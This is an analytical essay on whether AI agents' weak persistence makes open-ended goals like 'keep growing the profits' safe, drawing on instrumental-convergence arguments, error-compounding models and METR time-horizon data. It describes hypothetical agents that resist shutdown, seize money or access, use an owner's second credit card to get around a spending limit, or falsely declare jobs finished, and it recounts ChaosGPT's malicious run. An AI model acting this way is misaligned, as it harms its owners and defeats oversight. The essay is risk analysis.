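# Does the limited persistence of AI agents keep open-ended delegation safe?

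## The argument that delegation limits itself

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. This lets it take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, stores notes, retries failed steps and restarts the agent when it stops. Many of the jobs people give agents have a visible end, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip, but an objective like "maximize profit" is open-ended because no outcome would complete it.

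Suppose the owner of a small online kitchenware shop tells an agent to "keep growing the profits of my online shop". The agent can set prices, rewrite product pages, buy advertising and email suppliers. In good-faith delegation like this, the owner means no harm and expects the agent to read the instruction roughly as a sensible employee would. Since the early 2000s, writers on AI risk have used similar objectives to explain how a harmless-sounding goal could end in catastrophe. One reply is that delegation limits itself, because an agent's mistakes pile up and it stalls long before it comes close to causing a catastrophe. The opposing view is that agents' persistence is growing so fast that this protection will soon be gone.

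### The optimizer that never stops

The classic scenario starts with a chess robot. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that such a robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained the reasoning in steps. The robot has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the score rises with each game it wins against a good player. It can't win games while unplugged, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest expected score will act to stay plugged in. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, and more computing power would help it run its algorithms. The robot therefore has a reason to acquire both, by robbing banks and breaking into computers if need be, because its utility function puts no negative weight on theft or murder.

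Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought misleading. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that people have no drive to file their tax returns, although filing them serves most of the things people want. A more neutral term is "instrumental goal", meaning something useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that several such goals exist and that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, whatever their final goals. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

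The best-known version of the scenario is older than either of these papers. Bostrom (2003) described it in a few lines of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and returned to it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The programmers had good intentions even in the original story, but the analogy with the shop is loose. The paperclip machine's ultimate objective is built in, whereas the shop agent has a sentence in its instructions, which a model trained on human language has to interpret. Bostrom allowed in 2003 that one might ask a superintelligence to work out the real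 intention behind a request, which would lower the risk from clumsy wording.

An objective with no end gives the agent a reason to stay in operation and to acquire money and access. Let *d*ₜ be the extra profit that the agent's work adds in month *t*, and suppose the agent acts to make the total *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + … as large as it can. If the owner switches it off after month *T*, the total loses every term from *T* + 1 onward. As long as the agent expects those terms to be positive, staying in operation raises the total it expects, however much the shop has already earned. A dollar or a password acquired in the first month can also raise profit in every later month, so the agent has reason to make acquisitions that would be pointless for a one-week job.

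A finite goal weakens this reasoning but doesn't quite remove it. Bostrom considered an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing relevant by checking, it never has a reason to stop. Deadlines and goals that take few resources help more, according to *Superintelligence 12*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, because they leave little to gain from long-term investment. "Sell the last forty blue mugs by Friday" is such a goal, whereas "Keep growing the profits" has no deadline and can never be completed with few resources.

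Not every agent with an open-ended goal will try to accumulate resources. Bostrom noted that doing so may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire resources or turn them into something useful, and that the same may hold for agents facing competitors of similar power. A shop agent with a few hundred dollars for advertising is in that position. In an interview for Oxford University Press's blog, Bostrom said the paperclip agent might eliminate humans so that they could not switch it off, if it was powerful enough to get its way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

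The self-limiting argument depends on a further assumption about persistence. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said that such a system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. If one path were blocked, it would try another. Omohundro included this persistence in his definition of the agent rather than deriving it from having a goal, so real agents may have the goal but lack the persistence.

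### Two agents from the spring of 2023

The first agents that the public could give an open-ended goal clearly lacked persistence. At the end of March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and the model listed steps, searched the web or wrote files, read the results and prompted itself again. The program's sample role was an AI that would develop and run businesses with the sole goal of increasing its user's net worth, which is nearly the shop owner's instruction. Users soon complained that Auto-GPT repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished and ran up model fees while accomplishing little.

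Within days, an anonymous user set up a copy called ChaosGPT, gave it goals that included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance, and let it run without approving each action. It looked up nuclear weapons, made a note about the largest bomb ever detonated, tried and failed to enlist a second language model, and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but nothing further came of it.

These two cases support the argument less than they seem to. ChaosGPT's user gave it malicious goals, so it was no test of good-faith delegation. It also had little more than a search engine and a Twitter account to work with. A more persistent version would have had the same tools, so the episode doesn't show whether poor persistence kept it harmless or whether poor access and ability would have done so anyway. Auto-GPT is closer to the shop example, but an agent stuck in a loop keeps spending until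 someone ends the run or the credit runs out. Whether that is harmless depends on the step it repeats, since repeated web searches are merely wasteful but repeated orders to a supplier leave the shop with a bill.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the inference from stalling to safety needs four premises.

1. Harm of the classic kind needs long, coherent pursuit of one objective.
2. Today's agents break down well before they have pursued anything for that long.
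3. When they break down, they stop or fail harmlessly.
4. This will stay true for long enough to matter.

If the first three premises hold, the shop owner is safe from the classic scenario today. The fourth extends that conclusion to next year's agent. The conclusion covers only the classic scenario, in which the agent accumulates resources and removes obstacles to achieve its objective. An agent could still do real damage in a single step, for example by misplacing a decimal point and selling a month's stock at a tenth of its price.

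These premises reconstruct an inference people might draw from seeing agents stall, rather than quoting any one advocate. Many researchers hold premise 2. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, describes models that solve very hard problems in one pass but, when run in a loop, lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from the goal. It calls the gap between these two kinds of performance the main bottleneck between current ability and durable deployment. This finding is about usefulness, and concluding from it that open-ended delegation is safe also requires the other three premises.

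Other writers reach a reassuring conclusion for different reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence. His argument does not depend on agents having limited persistence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do base a safety argument on failure, but only on one kind. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early, in low-stakes settings, and would not get access to anything important.

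The reading group comes closest to premises 1 and 3 but leaves them as an open question. In its summary of Bostrom's chapter, the group observes that a catastrophic failure requires enough success to build an agent of unprecedented competence, while in many other failures the AI simply doesn't do much. The group then asks whether, if we fail, we are likely to have succeeded enough for our creation to take over the world. Someone can ask this without believing that the answer is reassuring, let alone that it will stay reassuring.

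### Run time, time horizon and persistence

Premises 1 and 2 are both about length, and people in this debate tend to confuse three different lengths. Run time is how long an agent operates by the clock, whatever it achieves. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Persistence is the ability to keep pursuing the same goal coherently over a long time, through errors, obstacles and interruptions.

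Run time, persistence and time horizon can vary independently. A shop agent that spends a month rewriting one product description has a long run time but almost no persistence. An agent that takes forty minutes to write a stock-control program that would take a programmer two days has shown a long time horizon on a short run. An agent that returned to the goal of higher profits after every interruption, but chose the wrong prices each time, would have persistence without much of a time horizon.

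Technical vocabulary adds to the confusion. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once (its context window), and whether information survives from one session to the next. A model with a small window can still work through a long task if its harness summarizes the work along the way. A model with a very large window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. So a larger window does not by itself make the shop agent more persistent.

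*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness kept an agent working for ten days at Salesforce, a business-software company. The agent's task was to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward). A clock started a fresh session of the model 211 times. Each session read the state of the project from files, decided what to do next, acted, and saved the new state, and a check prevented the session from ending before it had saved. The agent's working context was reset 47 times, and each time it resumed from the files. A watchdog program restarted the session that ran this loop if it died, and halted after repeated restarts. The agent referred 25 questions to a person, who checked in once a day.

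The agent ran for ten days. Nijkamp and colleagues, who are reporting on their own system, credit the harness for the agent's considerable persistence, since the model learned nothing between sessions. They call the run an existence proof, not a benchmark, and the agent's time horizon remains unknown because one success does not give a success rate. The task also had a checkable result, a fixed budget and rules about which decisions belonged to the person, whereas the shop owner has supplied one sentence. Even so, the run weakens the inference that an agent will lose track of a task because its model tends to, since the harness can restore what the model has lost.

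### What would count as evidence

Supporters and critics of the classic scenario largely agree on premise 1. A chess robot that forgets what it was doing would not go on to rob a bank. But the length that matters is the number of dependent steps, and software can complete a great many steps in an afternoon. Some worrying steps also come early. Suppose the shop agent reaches its advertising limit within the first hour, finds the owner's second credit card in an old email and uses it. It has acquired a resource and got round an obstacle, as Omohundro would predict, with hardly any persistence. To support the premise, someone would have to work through concrete routes from an ordinary goal to serious harm and count the steps on the shortest ones. Records of deployed agents would also help if they showed when in a run such actions occur.

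The claim that today's agents eventually break down has the most data behind it, but much of that data measures something related rather than the claim itself. Time horizons are measured on tasks that have an end and a way of scoring them, and the shop has neither. Chen and colleagues report that these horizons are growing at a roughly exponential rate, though this is not a settled law. Testing the premise requires long runs on open-ended goals, with good harnesses and with obstacles, in which someone checks whether the agent is still pursuing the goal it was given. Rare cases matter more here than the typical one. If only one shop agent in ten thousand kept working for a year, the typical owner would only see agents stall, yet a hundred out of a million such agents would still be running. A 50% success rate is little help in estimating how many agents would last that long. That estimate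 requires a model of how failures accumulate, such as one in which the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far, stays constant.

Premise 3, that failure is harmless, looks like the weakest of the four even before any data come in. *Superintelligence 12* uses the example of a satellite navigator, which probably won't work at all if it is wired wrongly, but will competently guide you to the wrong place if you enter the wrong address. Chen and colleagues list failures of both kinds. An agent that declares a half-finished job done has stopped, and the shop owner is merely disappointed. An agent that has drifted from "grow profits" to "grow sales" may go on discounting everything in the shop as skilfully as before. Testing the premise therefore requires a record of what agents did after they went wrong, including what they spent, deleted or sent before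 anyone noticed. Counts of failed tasks aren't enough, because they don't distinguish agents that stopped from agents that kept acting.

Premise 4 is a forecast about harnesses as well as models, because an owner can change an agent's persistence overnight by moving the same model from a plain loop to a harness like the Salesforce one. Past good conduct is also an uncertain guide. Bostrom warned that an agent whose goal is best served by cooperation will behave well only while that remains true, and that its behaviour would turn at once when circumstances changed. An agent too weak to gain anything by working around its owner could have a spotless record for the same reason. The natural measure of "long enough to matter" is the time it takes to put another protection in place, such as spending limits that the agent cannot lift or monitoring that detects drift within the hour. If that takes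 two years, three years of stalling would be long enough, but with only one, the shop owner would spend a year relying on a limit that no longer exists.

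## The mathematics of compounding errors

The usual reason for expecting agents to stall is that errors compound over a long job. Suppose that the shop agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier, and that a single wrong step ruins the job. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

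Setting *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time: *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). This comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the run about ten times longer, because ln(*p*) is very close to minus the error rate when errors are rare.

The formula that explains why long jobs fail also shows how small gains in per-step accuracy could soon make them succeed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stresses this hopeful implication. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test that scores single steps, so people may conclude from such tests that progress has slowed, even though the model can now finish jobs ten times as long.

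### Errors that the agent can't take back

The best-known version of the argument concerns text rather than actions. An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued since March 2023 that such models are doomed. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the reasoning from his slides. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This probability falls as the answer gets longer, a decline LeCun called "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

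LeCun added in a Twitter thread, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem. That is true of the formula, but if training cuts *e* by a factor of a hundred, answers can be a hundred times longer before they go wrong as often. Eventual failure doesn't help the shop owner, who needs the agent to fail before it has done enough to be dangerous.

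The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot correct them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The second assumption probably matters more. One reply in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* is that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise with length.

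The result depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from errors. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of knocking the agent off course, and each step it spends off course has a 20% chance of bringing it back. In the long run, it is on course for 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20) of the time, or about 95%. With the same error rate but no recovery, its chance of still being on course after 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and asks whether its assumptions hold for trained systems guided by a verifier.

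The shop agent will make both kinds of error. It can correct a wrong price on a kettle the next morning, after a few bad sales, but it may not be able to return 5,000 kettles it ordered by mistake. No formula can predict how often each kind occurs.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord carried the argument over from tokens to agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and had recorded how long people needed for the same work. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. With a constant hazard rate like this, success falls off in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

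S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here S(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model has one unknown, so one measurement fixes the whole curve and any further measurement tests it. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The best agent METR had tested at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR had fitted a log-logistic curve, which has two adjustable numbers, to each agent's results. Ord's simpler curve fitted some agents better and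 others worse, and did about as well overall.

He treated the fit as indirect evidence about the cause. One would expect a constant hazard if long tasks consist of many subtasks, if failing any subtask fails the whole task, and if agents are poor at recovering from their earlier mistakes. This mechanism would add to the support that the track record gives premise 2, that today's agents break down early.

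Ord called the evidence for a constant hazard rate merely suggestive. He had not run a formal statistical comparison and did not know whether the pattern would hold for other tasks. METR's tasks could all be scored by a program, involved no other agents and had lax resource limits, whereas the shop has competitors, suppliers and a budget. People didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would have reduced their success rate to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

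### Why the shape of the curve matters

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity, which adds an exponent *k*:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is Ord's original model. With *k* below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail in the next hour. Ord changed his mind because *k* was statistically significantly below 1 for every model in the data. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves a fit. He reports that the values cluster around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but their *k* was nearly the same as that of older models.

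An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours illustrates the effect on long tasks. A constant hazard with the same half-life would put the 80% horizon at about 5 hours, not 3.1. A Weibull curve with *k* of about 0.69 fits both horizons, as does a log-logistic curve like METR's. The table extends all three curves to tasks lasting a working week, a month and a year.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* ≈ 0.69 | Log-logistic |
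|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| 167 hours (a month) | 0.07% | 3% | 12% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | practically none | 1 in 280 million | 1.7% |

The last three rows extrapolate beyond the measured range and are not findings about any agent. They show how little the measurements constrain success rates on longer tasks. At a week, the three curves are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with noisy data. At a month, the Weibull curve gives about 40 times as many successes as the constant hazard, and at a year the log-logistic curve gives millions of times as many as the Weibull. The claim that an agent with a 16-hour horizon has no real chance of completing a month of work therefore depends on an assumed curve.

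Existing data are also not enough to choose between the Weibull and log-logistic models. According to Ord, the log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but he slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible in advance. The models also diverge for very short tasks, with a twentyfold difference in his estimates of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time. He concludes that such figures are deeply uncertain.

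A falling hazard does not necessarily mean that agents get better as they work. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that tasks may differ in difficulty per minute, and that averaging over them would also produce a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half the tasks and 64 hours on the other half. At a length of 16 hours, 93% of its successes are on the easier tasks, so the average hazard has fallen even though the hazard within each group is constant. If agents really do get better as they work, the shop owner's agent is likely to keep going once it survives its first week. If the pattern comes from a mixture of tasks, its long-term survival depends on whether running a shop is one of the easier tasks, which we can't tell from METR's tasks.

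### What a mistake does to the next step

The curves above compare agents' success on short and long tasks, but they don't show how the error rate changes within a single run. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not cause the errors. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

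All but the two smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, though the task required no more knowledge or planning from them. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption that *p* is constant.

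This decline had two plausible explanations. Models often do worse as the text in front of them grows, whatever it contains. Models are also trained to predict likely continuations, and after a record full of mistakes, the likely continuation might be another mistake. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

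When the record contained no errors, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and using larger models did not fix this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It gives the stalling argument a stronger mechanism than LeCun's, which assumes a constant chance of error, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

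The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had shifted these models from continuing the text towards getting the task right. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting older turns helped the models that answered directly, though this works only when the deleted turns aren't needed later. Asking models to check their own totals helped much less, because they made mistakes while checking and used up their context windows sooner.

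Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one go. One test supplied many words at once and measured the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The leading models that answered directly managed no more than six words. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the sharp decline that made long runs look hopeless occurred mainly when models answered without reasoning first, a practice that was already going out of date.

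Adding numbers is very different from running a shop. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and several plans may be correct. They also reviewed a published set of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating a bad search or building on a false belief about their progress. They classified the failures by hand and acknowledge that judging single steps in such runs is subjective. Still, the results suggest that the shop agent's own notes could cause trouble. If it wrongly records on Monday that a supplier has confirmed an order, a fresh session on Tuesday inherits the mistake.

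### A million steps without an error

Another way to keep errors from compounding is to correct each one before the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier experiments, language models went wrong after at most a few hundred.

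Their system, MAKER, hands each move to a new agent. The agent sees only the general strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move together with the position that results. Since it never sees the long history, there is no record of past mistakes to imitate. Several agents answer the same question independently, and the system accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, the vote comes out right with probability

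*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

Voting on each step can overturn the compounding argument under the right conditions. At 99% accuracy per step and without voting, there is virtually no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises that chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a vastly longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

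In the actual run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase, and required a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly. But the votes were less independent than the formula assumes, and some positions were far harder for the model than others for no apparent reason. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, since either was a sign that the model had become confused. This greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

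Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly improved results on their running-total task. A likely reason for the contrast with MAKER is that their voters all shared the same long record, whereas each of MAKER's started from a clean description of the puzzle. Voting removes accidental slips but not errors the voters share. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of going to the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%.

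This is a serious restriction for the shop. The researchers supplied the strategy for the puzzle and divided it into steps in advance, and each step had exactly one correct answer under that strategy. "Keep growing the profits" comes with no list of steps, and a teapot has no correct price for independent agents to converge on. If the model is wrong about discounts, a vote among its copies will confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues leave planning to future work, apart from promising early trials on multiplying large numbers, and they acknowledge that some important problems may not break into small enough steps.

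"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" argues that dividing a task into very small steps makes AI safer, because each agent sees and controls so little that it is easier to audit and agents find it harder to collude. No single agent in MAKER, the system the paper describes, has a long-lived aim. The program around the agents carries the task from one move to the next. But the result weakens the case for relying on poor persistence as a safeguard, because a small model that is very bad at long tasks took part in a flawless run of a million steps without becoming more persistent.

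### Restarts and large numbers of runs

Most owners will not arrange votes on every step, but they will restart an agent that fails. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *q*, a success takes 1/*q* attempts on average. The forum post *On economics of a s i agents* gives the example of an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours on a 40-hour task. The agent needs 256 attempts on average under a constant hazard, but about 20 under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.7, where the hazard falls over time. For an 80-hour task, the figures are 65,536 and about 125. A falling hazard therefore makes retrying expensive rather than wholly impractical.

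The same post warns against splitting a long plan among fresh agents, since each one starts again at the high early hazard. In the 16-hour example, the Weibull curve gives an agent a 65% chance of completing an eight-hour day. A month of 21 such days, with a new agent each day and no retries, has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of success, compared with 3% for a single agent working straight through.

But it makes a great difference if something can check each day's work and, when the day has gone wrong, restore the state saved the evening before. The month then takes about 32 day-long attempts on average, compared with about 30 under a constant hazard, so the shape of the curve matters far less than it does for unbroken runs. Saved state of this kind kept the ten-day Salesforce run going. For a shop, the check is the harder part, because a good day's profit can hide a bad decision. Restoring yesterday's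 files also doesn't undo an email already sent to a supplier.

Even without restarts, many long tasks will succeed if enough people delegate them. Suppose 100,000 owners each give an agent with the 16-hour horizon a month of work. The constant hazard predicts about 70 complete successes, the Weibull curve about 3,000 and the log-logistic about 12,000. Even if each delegation had only a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success among the 100,000 would be roughly 10%.

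This last calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when the agents share a model and a harness. A shared flaw could stop all of them at the same obstacle, and a software update that fixes the flaw could let them all get past it on the same day. If each agent's chance of success is unchanged, the average number of successes is too, but the successes would tend to cluster. A long period without any would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than if the runs were independent.

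These successes, though, don't show agents pursuing a goal without end. All the formulas describe finishing a task, and the shop owner's open-ended instruction has no length *t* to put into the curve. An agent might finish every job in a month's list perfectly and then wait for the next list. So we can't infer from the chance of finishing a 167-hour task whether an agent would choose new tasks for itself in month two, or whether those tasks would still serve the owner's goal.

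Tests can also underestimate how long an agent can keep a business running. A task usually fails if one essential part is wrong, but a business survives many mistakes, so an agent that would fail most month-long tests might still run a business for months.

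## Tests of how long a task agents can complete

Ord's curves use data from METR, whose measurements are probably the most widely quoted evidence on how far an agent gets before it fails. These measurements bear directly on premise 2, that today's agents break down early. METR has tested successive models, and since 2023 the point at which they fail has moved from tasks that take a person a few minutes to tasks that take more than a day.

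### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, proposes expressing an agent's ability in units of human work because it is unclear what benchmark scores mean in the real world.

METR therefore starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates as it tests new models, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, so a single slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary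 average. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates or the time taken by someone who was checking that the task worked.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR puts a model into a harness, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and runs it six times on each task in a larger set, for roughly 1,000 runs. (Earlier evaluations used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) An agent works in many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text, and a program scores the result. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a task marked as done without doing the intended work. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the scores.

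The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task for a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a chance of 80%, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal 1/4, which puts the 80% horizon at *h* × 4^(−1/β).

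Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons were far apart, at 4 hours 49 minutes and only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.58, a very gentle slope. Under Ord's original constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a horizon of nearly five hours does not mean that it has an even chance of completing every five-hour task. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first set of tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting a failed agent would therefore help with some tasks of a given length but not others.

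### Four minutes to sixteen hours

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) traced METR's figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The table also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord used; Claude Opus 4.5; and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its page in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
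| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

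The individual figures are less reliable than the trend. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when it changed its test tasks. However, METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old ones' margins of error. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The longest horizons are hard to measure because the most capable agents fail too few of the tasks. Failures are needed to locate the point where the curve crosses 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set. Its true horizon could have been as short as 5 hours or as long as 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She pointed out that METR has few very long tasks and that the human times for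 them are more often guesses than measurements. Her colleague David Rein wrote on Twitter, in a post that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

This noise is a problem for anyone relying on premise 2, because the estimates are most uncertain for the newest agents, which are the ones people will use. Most of that uncertainty is above the estimate rather than below it.

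### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new set of tasks, TH2, was a response to agents becoming too capable for the old one. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

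The length of task that agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. That is slower than January's estimate of 89 days and close to the four months that people associated with METR's chart. It also means the steep rise of the past two years wasn't simply a product of tasks that had become too easy. If agents had been close to a limit just beyond the old tasks, it should have shown up on much longer ones.

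But the new tasks exposed a weakness in the models' judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

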